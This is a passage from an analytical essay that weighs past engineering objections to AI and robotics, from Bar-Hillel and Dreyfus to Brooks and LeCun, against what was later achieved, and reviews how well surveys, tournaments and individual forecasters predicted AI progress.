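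Brooks's second objection is that full-sized walking humanoids are unsafe to stand near. Today's humanoids keep their balance by pumping energy into stiff, motor-driven legs, which can hit hard when the robot falls. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass goes up eightfold, and so does the energy needed to move it in the same way. A full-sized humanoid may therefore be dangerous even if a small one seems safe, and Brooks advises staying three meters away from it. A commenter writing as an employee of Agility Robotics, a humanoid maker, replied that robots can work in fenced areas for now, and called the company's 24-month plan for a robot safe enough to work outside them conservative. Skeptics can check that forecast around September 2027.

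In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks listed twelve things that anyone who believes the humanoid robot companies must accept. Ten describe the robots as he saw them. They had not demonstrated any practical work. They gripped things slowly, usually by pinching them, and had not shown skilled use of several fingers. Remote operators controlled them in live demonstrations, and would do so in customers' homes. They were dangerous to stand near while walking, could not get up after a fall, ran for minutes on a charge, could not recharge themselves and could not physically support a frail person. The other two are chief executives' promises that the robots will do many or all human tasks within a few years, and that people will adopt them far faster than they adopted mobile phones or the internet.

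The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because a believer in the forecast can accept all ten descriptions and expect most of them to change. Battery life and charging are ordinary product problems, and Brooks gives no reason to think they will last. He does give reasons to think the problems with touch and safe walking will last, and his argument depends mostly on those two. His point about adoption is also strong, and may be enough on its own to refute the forecast for 2030, even if the robots improve quickly.

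Brooks reported little change in his mid-2026 update. He knew of no robot that could repeatedly do even one of the physical tasks of caring for an old person, such as helping somebody out of bed. The homes in the companies' videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Humanoids were hardly closer to delivering packages than they had been in a 2019 promotional film. He therefore marked two of his robot predictions for 2028 as correct, eighteen months early. He knows the field as well as anyone, but he also runs a company that competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, and he decides what counts as a demonstration. It is more persuasive that some humanoid makers agree with him. The head of one startup told an industry summit that humanoids were "not yet well defined products", the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025.

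Brooks can be too quick to dismiss a product. In January 2026 he said that Tesla's planned taxi with no steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment and might never arrive. By that November Tesla had launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), although federal regulators opened an investigation a day later. He may still be right, because a launch doesn't establish a working service at scale.

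He currently forecasts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Nobody can score this forecast because he has not said how good a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed a better test, a set of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one, a humanoid robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

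## Which engineering objections were overcome, and how long did it take?

It is too early to judge Brooks's objection about robot hands, but several older objections have been settled, so we can compare what the critics wrote with what engineers later did.

### The box in the pen

In the 1950s, many researchers thought that computers would soon translate documents without human help. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) used a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box to try to show that they were wrong. The story contains the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to pick one, because few languages use the same word for both. English speakers pick the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes,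 writing pens and playpens are.

Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make this choice. He was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field. Weaver had suggested that a reader who sees enough of the words around an ambiguous word can always tell what it means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who use knowledge that is not in the text.

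Bar-Hillel's colleagues always asked why they couldn't give the machine that knowledge. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. They work these facts out when they need them. He allowed that a machine might do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for one.

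Bar-Hillel was inconsistent about how strong his conclusion was. In some places he said only that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the "foreseeable future", while in others he said the last few percent of cases were beyond "every conceivable effort". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) said it seemed "quite certain" that automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

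He was right about the foreseeable future, and his practical advice to build machines that help translators and to keep a human editor was good for decades. He was also right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to supply that knowledge deliberately. Large language models acquire much of it by learning to predict words in an enormous amount of text, and they apply it roughly as Weaver suggested, by looking at many surrounding words.

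It is hard to say exactly when the objection was overcome, because whether machines now match professional translators depends on the languages and the kind of text. The narrower problem of using background knowledge to resolve an ambiguity is easier to date, because researchers later built a test for it. Language models passed that test in 2019, 59 years after Bar-Hillel's paper.

### A chess champion within ten years

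Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was by contrast too optimistic. At a 1957 meeting of operations researchers, he presented four forecasts that he had made with Allen Newell, and he later confirmed this in an email (Simon 1998). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

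Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed the field's progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The only improvement Dreyfus could find in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board instead of a reduced one. No program could play "even amateur chess", he wrote. Machine translation was doing worse, after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it.

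Dreyfus also expected chess programs to stay weak. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially, so a program can't examine them all and has to discard the unpromising ones early. To do that, it must judge such things as whether a piece is in danger. But danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of those judgments depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player leaves these ideas vague until a decision requires more precision. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do this, so it would either play crudely or get stuck in circular reasoning.

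He concluded that digital computers could make only limited progress in chess and no significant progress in translating natural language. He thought further progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

Dreyfus's 1965 account of the existing programs was accurate, but it was out of date within two years. In 1966 and 1967, Richard Greenblatt of MIT developed Mac Hack VI, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack* describes as the first program to play in human tournaments and receive a rating. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (Braun, 2017) recounts that Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, agreed to play the program in 1967 and lost. The defeat showed the danger of expecting progress to stay stalled because it had stalled for nine years, which is also a form of trend extrapolation.

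Simon's deadline passed the same year with no computer close to winning the championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on May 11, 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*), forty years after Simon's ten-year forecast.

Deep Blue was a digital computer, so it also refuted Dreyfus's limit on chess, 32 years after he proposed it. It won largely by searching a huge number of positions. Dreyfus had underestimated how well a machine can play using crude judgments when it can check them by looking several moves further ahead.

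Dreyfus's objection about language is easier to defend. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had wondered whether engineers could build a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs of his day, and neural networks fit Shannon's description much better than those programs did. But he had also explicitly ruled out ordinary digital computers, and he was wrong about that, because neural networks run on them.

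### The test that was supposed to be Google-proof

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on much the same difficulty as the box in the pen. Its questions come in pairs that differ by only a word or two. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must say what "it" is. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, will get about half the answers right. These pairs are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

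In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern called the test "Google-proof" because a large collection of English text would probably not help much. They thought it "wildly implausible" that word statistics could reveal the answer to Winograd's own example. They were objecting to the use of text statistics, and did not set a date or say that machines would never pass.

For several years they seemed to be right. The only competition ever held, in 2016, attracted six programs. The best scored 58% on a set of similar questions about pronouns. Most of the others relied on knowledge entered by hand to fit the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018, systems built on BERT, an early language model, did no better on one version of the test than a program that always gives the most common answer.

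In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 questions, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. Both teams used language models trained on large collections of text. The claim that such collections would not help had lasted seven years, and nearly all the visible progress came in the final year.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, accept that machines have largely overcome the challenge but say that common sense remains unsolved. The group includes Marcus and two of the three people who wrote the "Google-proof" claim. Their position partly raises the standard after the fact, since the original paper said that a correct answer required thinking.

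But others had warned from the start that the test might prove less than its inventors hoped. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the inventors, that clever engineers would find tricks for this narrow problem without addressing the general problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it, as Kocijan later did while he was a graduate student.

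The scores were also somewhat inflated. Researchers found that word associations alone could answer 37 of the 273 questions, for example because people repair roofs more often than trees. When another group used stricter scoring and tried to remove such clues, the models' results dropped significantly. Those models date from 2021 or earlier, so the drop is weak evidence about current ones, but it does make 2019 an optimistic date for when models gained the ability the test was meant to measure.

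### A raven with a key in its mouth

Vague objections often persist because nobody agrees on what would refute them. The two sides of one dispute about image generators avoided this problem by turning the objection into a bet.

In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most of the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander wrote that he expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed, because he thought the failures showed that these systems lacked any internal model of the world. To him, a real solution seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a full human-like intelligence.

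Under the terms given in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander would win $100 if the best model available on June 1, 2025 drew at least three of five requested scenes correctly in every detail, with ten tries at each. One request was for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven perched on a woman's shoulder holds a key in its mouth. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, would settle any disagreement.

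After three months, Scott Alexander claimed to have won his bet on compositionality in image models, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted one scene out of five, and Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024 they tested DALL-E 3 and accepted two. Surge AI reported that the model still failed to draw bells on tails and foxes wearing lipstick. Forecasters had expected faster progress. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community put the chance of success that year at about 90%.

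By December 2024 the result was close. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a user of the forum LessWrong counted four of the five scenes as correct. Alexander counted three in Imagen 3 pictures from the same month. On the final day of the bet, ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five correctly on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was poor. He predicted "a few months", and it took two and a half or three years. Vitor was wrong about how deep the problem was, but anyone who took his side on the 2023 question would have beaten the forecasters.

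In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that the model had met the terms but denied that it had solved the general problem of understanding a whole from its parts and how they fit together. Alexander supplied some evidence for Marcus's view. He asked 4o for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. The model couldn't get everything right. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember all of a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison.

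Marcus's *Image generation* describes another test, in which Google's Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw horses riding astronauts. It also had great trouble drawing watches that showed any time other than 10:10, the usual time in advertisements. These are good test cases because they show whether a model follows the request or reproduces the images most common in its training data.

The horse example soon became outdated. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. One picture that somebody chose to share is evidence that the model can draw such a scene, but not that it can do so reliably. Four failures by a single model were not strong evidence that the problem would last, either.

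### What a house cat knows

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, had a broader objection of the same kind. In the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the most intelligent machines had less common sense than a house cat. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because the teenager already knows how objects behave, and so can tell that driving off a cliff is a bad idea without trying it. A program that learned purely by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

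LeCun's most famous example, from 2022, is an object resting on a table. Everyone knows that if somebody pushes the table, the object will move with it, but people rarely write this down, so LeCun doubted that a language model could learn it from text. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. Text turned out to contain much more information about the physical world than he had supposed, even if few sentences state it directly. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun had himself called training networks to fill in missing words "unbelievably successful" for language.

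LeCun had a specific reason to expect more trouble with video. A network can fill in a missing word by scoring every word in the dictionary, perhaps 100,000 of them. No such list exists for the next few seconds of a video, which could continue in endless ways. He told Fridman that nobody knew how to represent all those possibilities properly.

He has not withdrawn the general claim. According to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he says language models are "never going to get there" on everyday matters that need common sense, and certainly not on planning. The claim about planning now looks doubtful for computer work, since agents can complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

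LeCun's argument looks much stronger for housework. The Decoder quotes him as saying that there are still no robots that can clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher. A critic could complain that clearing a table is much harder than answering the earlier question about one, but the newer example follows from his original argument. He was already saying in the podcast that machines needed to learn from video and from the effects of their own actions.

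### Mathematics, and who gets the credit

Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967 also failed, though some people thought it had nearly come true. Dreyfus found that W. R. Ashby, a leading scientist, had praised a program for a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years, but Pappus had found the same proof in about 300 AD. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program, said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

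According to Alexander, Marcus responded in 2020 to GPT-2's failure to add 2 and 1 by saying it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". Alexander's 2025 essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had compared working with a newer model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. If the objection was that language models could not do real mathematics, it took about six years to overcome.

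Skeptics can reply that a language model did not do this alone. Many AI systems for mathematics can run code, search through many attempts and use a proof checker, a conventional program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker is traditional symbolic AI, which Marcus had called for combining with neural networks. On this view, engineers accepted the skeptics' claim that networks alone were not enough when they added the missing parts.

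This reply is partly right. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 independent attempts. Without a checker, it is nearly useless, because someone would have to read 1,000 proofs on average to find a correct one. With a checker, it can make 5,000 attempts and discard the failures, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%.

But the checker can't help a model that never produces a correct proof, even in 5,000 attempts. This is why attaching a proof checker to GPT-2 would not have made it good at mathematics. The model has to come up with the idea, which skeptics said a text predictor could not do.

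Deep Blue won through search and chess knowledge that people had built in, so its victory supports those who favored older methods. But on the Winograd schemas, programs with hand-built knowledge scored no better than chance, and language models succeeded without it. LeCun described a similar change in speech recognition and translation, where engineers began with many hand-made components and ended with one large network that learns the whole task. Nobody could have predicted from a general preference for hybrids which of these problems would need one.

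Whether the network or the checker deserves the credit hardly matters when judging a dated forecast. A forecast that AI will prove a major theorem by a given year comes true whether or not the system uses a checker. The objection that networks alone will not do it counts against such a forecast only if there is also reason to think that nobody will add what is missing. The dispute matters more for tasks that have no checker. No program can certify that a legal opinion is sound or a translation faithful in the way that software can verify a formal proof, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about those tasks than it first appears.

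### How long the objections lasted

| Objection | Strength | Made | Overcome | What overcame it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer cannot use knowledge of the world to choose a word's meaning (Bar-Hillel) | Never, though sometimes only "foreseeable future" | 1960 | About 2019, judging by Winograd schemas | Language models trained on large collections of text | About 59 |
| No program plays even amateur chess (Dreyfus) | A description of 1965 | 1965 | 1967 | A better program | 2 |
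| Digital computers can make only limited progress in chess (Dreyfus) | Not with this kind of machine | 1965 | 1997 | Search on much faster hardware | 32 |
| Text statistics will not solve Winograd schemas (Levesque and colleagues) | Not with this method | 2012 | 2019 | Language models trained on large collections of text | 7 |
| Language models cannot do real mathematics | Not with this method | 2020 | 2026 | Better models, often with added tools | About 6 |
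| Composing a scene correctly is "AI-complete" (Vitor) | Not without a general solution to AI | 2022 | 2025 | Better image models | 3 |
| Language models cannot learn from text how objects behave (LeCun) | Not with this method | 2022 | In conversation only | Better language models | Partly standing |

People often conclude from such cases that the early critics were right about the near term but wrong about what machines could eventually do. This describes Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus fairly well, since their arguments supported the correct prediction that neither machine translation nor a computer chess champion would arrive by 1970. It describes the recent critics less well, because their objections lasted years rather than decades. Even Bar-Hillel was only partly wrong about what was possible, because he correctly identified what a translation program would need and erred only about whether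 a machine could acquire it.

The last column appears to show that more recent objections were overcome faster. Some of this trend may be real, but some of it arises because the table includes only objections that have already been overcome. An objection from 2022 that is in the table cannot have lasted more than about four years, while one that will last thirty years won't appear in a table like this until the 2050s. Testing whether objections are really overcome faster now would require listing all the serious ones from a given year, including those since forgotten, and following each one.

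Selection affects the whole list in a similar way, because a philosopher who loses to a chess program makes a better story than a critic whose objection remains true. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often engineering objections are overcome.

Dreyfus's 1965 table of tasks is a slightly fairer sample, because he chose the tasks before anyone knew the outcome. Two of its four columns list eight tasks that he thought digital computers would handle badly or not at all, including solving riddles, translating natural language, recognizing distorted patterns, playing chess and Go, planning complex work and proving theorems in the harder parts of mathematics. Computers can now do all eight to a useful standard. The table was nearly all correct as a forecast for the following ten years, but nearly all wrong as a permanent limit. It is still only one critic's list, and none of the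 eight tasks requires a body.

The most durable objections now seem to be about robotics. No robot does general housework, and the dexterity that Brooks wrote about is still missing. LeCun thinks this is because robots lack the right experience. In The Decoder's summary of his argument, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, as much data as the largest language models train on, and has learned from it how gravity works and that hidden objects still exist. The article gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, but at that rate a child would take in 10^14 bytes in only about 1,400 waking hours. Four years would give more than ten times as much, which would help his case. The amount of data is not an obstacle in itself, though. LeCun told Fridman that YouTube probably has enough video for a machine to learn what a cat knows, but that no one has worked out how to train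 it.

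## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments give a fairer picture than a list of famous objections, because their organizers set the questions before anyone knows the answers and later score both the failures and the successes. The results from before 2025 are dated, since most of those forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but they include the only scored forecasts that looked more than a year or two ahead.

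### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The best-known result is their median date for human-level AI, 2056. They also estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or composing a hit song, to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, pointed out that many of these dates fell within ten years, so people could later check how reliable the experts were. Such a check is useful because experts can forecast poorly. In a long-term study the paper cites, political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

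In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the survey's forecasts with what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that 10 of the survey's 32 tasks had become feasible, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine. The experts' Brier score was 0.19, though a later version of the analysis gives 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

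The result looks less impressive in another comparison, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each task a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21 (0.3125 × 0.6875). The researchers didn't know that number in advance, so they deserve credit for getting the overall pace nearly right. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, although he did this only once.

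He also tested how the score would change if the experts had been more or less optimistic. Making every date 1.5 times further away, or 1.5 times closer, worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.26 or 0.27. A smaller shift, by a factor of 1.2, gave 0.25 for later dates but only 0.21 for earlier ones. These comparisons are rough because he didn't interpolate between the experts' forecasts. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, he counted it as 10% for every year in between, so a small change in the dates could move a task straight from 10% to 50%.

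The experts' forecasts were accurate in total, but AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics.

The answers also depended on the wording. The researchers gave a median of 40 years when asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, but a median probability of 30% when asked how likely it was within 40 years. A disagreement between two surveys that is smaller than this is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

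AI Impacts ran a similar survey in mid-2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, but ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey.

### A mathematics score three years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022 and about 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt thought even this was aggressive. On June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, researchers announced a model that scored 50.3%.

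The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. They predicted 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. The results on both benchmarks fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that they fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

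The forecasters had almost no trend to go on, because researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021. That is a better excuse for their errors than the small prizes, which came to only about $20 per forecaster per question. Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 for a separate forecast from a group with a strong record, and even in that forecast, the score a model reached in 2022 was near the 75th percentile for 2026.

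Progress on video recognition was slightly faster than predicted. The only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast tested whether image classifiers still work after someone has altered the pictures to fool them. The forecasters expected a score of 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%. Of the benchmarks, this one was the closest to skeptics' usual complaint that AI fails when conditions change. It is only one test and the gap is small, but the result is consistent with the slow progress in robotics after 2016.

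Steinhardt repeated the contest for 2023, and forecasters underestimated progress again. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI experts underestimated it even more.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on other measures

The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and the foundation published a review (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

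The review tested for bias by checking where each true value fell within the range of values that Metaculus had predicted. If forecasters are unbiased, about half of the true values should be above the middle of the prediction, a tenth should be in the top tenth, and so on. Across all 69 questions, the true values were spread about this evenly, but this was because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Benchmark scores tended to be higher than predicted, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than predicted, though chance could explain that difference.

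The review is cautious, for good reasons, about concluding that AI does better on tests than in the real world. One of the computing measures covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

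Metaculus forecasts on numerical questions about AI were only a little better than guessing. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Metaculus scores numerical questions by how much probability a forecast put close to the true value, and these questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Neither prize money nor more forecasters helped. When a critic claimed that the site's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were near chance, Metaculus replied with a larger analysis in which its AI forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Both sides could be roughly right, since forecasts can reliably beat chance by a small margin.

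### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most informative contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions across many fields. The others were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or biological threats. The organizers rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading one another. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the whole century.

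The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to AI developments that later occurred. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
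| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. The superforecasters as a group had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

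Superforecasters probably did worse here because they tend to give dramatic changes low odds. Most such changes don't happen by the date in the question, so this habit produces a good record until a field starts to move quickly. It seems to have done little harm to their overall accuracy. Across all 38 questions, they were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

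The institute compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

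The choice of questions helped the rules somewhat, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result covers bioweapons and solar power as well as AI, so it doesn't show that a trend line drawn in 2022 would have predicted the olympiad medal.

The participants expected far too much of green energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, which was 60 times the actual 0.01 million. Giving more weight to unsolved engineering problems would have improved these forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

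The institute found no sign that people who worry about AI forecast more or less accurately than people who don't. It compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI a year later. The 421 people who replied were mostly early in their careers and expected very rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, helped analyze the results.

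| Benchmark | Task | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research, where 1 matches a human expert | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
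| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. They were made only a year ahead, and the forecasters had grown used to rapid progress. The forecasters also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the true value between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

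The FrontierMath forecast may have been accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. Combining the two gave a figure that was almost exactly right.

The errors on Cybench and OSWorld are more relevant to engineering objections. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI inferred two main causes from the few dozen explanations that respondents left. Some respondents focused on how hard the contest problems were and paid little attention to how quickly scores had been rising. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish a high score, since it would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. On OSWorld, the more cautious respondents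 argued that the test required language models to understand what is on a screen, which was difficult for them. Models were weak at this, but they can do many of the tasks by typing commands, without looking at the screen.

Arguments for rapid progress could also mislead people. Respondents forecasting scores on SWE-Bench Verified said that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that the newest models were especially suited to coding. Epoch AI thinks both claims were correct, but the median forecast was still seven points too high.

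The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges included it. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. The rating covered giving meaningful help to novices, as well as inventing new kinds of weapon. Many had argued that models could not invent such weapons, which was true as far as Epoch AI knows. The respondents overestimated only public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem when about 0.6% did.

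People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than people who expected such machines later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, finished third in that survey. In January 2026 she published predictions for the coming year, and on August 13 she scored ten of them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The ten predictions covered five areas, with two tasks in each. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one.

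By August, AI had clearly done two of the five easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game without special help and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, where several systems earned perfect scores. It could probably also make a simple story game from a one-paragraph request, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Nobody had shown an AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, though Cotra thought all the necessary components existed.

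AI had not clearly done any of the five harder tasks. It came closest to writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, because agents had proved more than a dozen open results. Cotra had mainly had the mathematics in mind and felt that this prediction was wrong in spirit, but other people doubted that an agent could explain its proof well enough to write the paper. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Cotra thought weak reliability and judgment would matter most on a project of that size.

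Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But her stated probabilities were holding up well. If AI also managed the video by December, and the mathematics counted, it would have done four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, as her percentages implied.

Cotra also forecast the time horizon, the length of software tasks that the best model can complete half the time. In January it was about five hours. By her account, the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she guessed 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. In February, a new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. By early March, according to Planned Obsolescence, the January forecast already felt much too conservative, and Cotra now guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate,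 on new and harder tasks, was up to 27 hours. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but so far her January forecast looks much more accurate than her March one.

In Planned Obsolescence, she notes that her earlier forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. This is the opposite of what the common view, that AI does well on tests but disappoints customers, would suggest.

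### Thirty-three hits in 69

The State of AI Report ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous set. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if partly right predictions count as half. The latest set had the lowest share of hits, two out of ten.

It is hard to say whether a score of 48% is good. The report attaches no probabilities to its predictions, and most concern specific events that were unlikely, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A forecaster could score 90% by making only safe predictions, such as that companies will keep releasing models. The authors also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each verdict.

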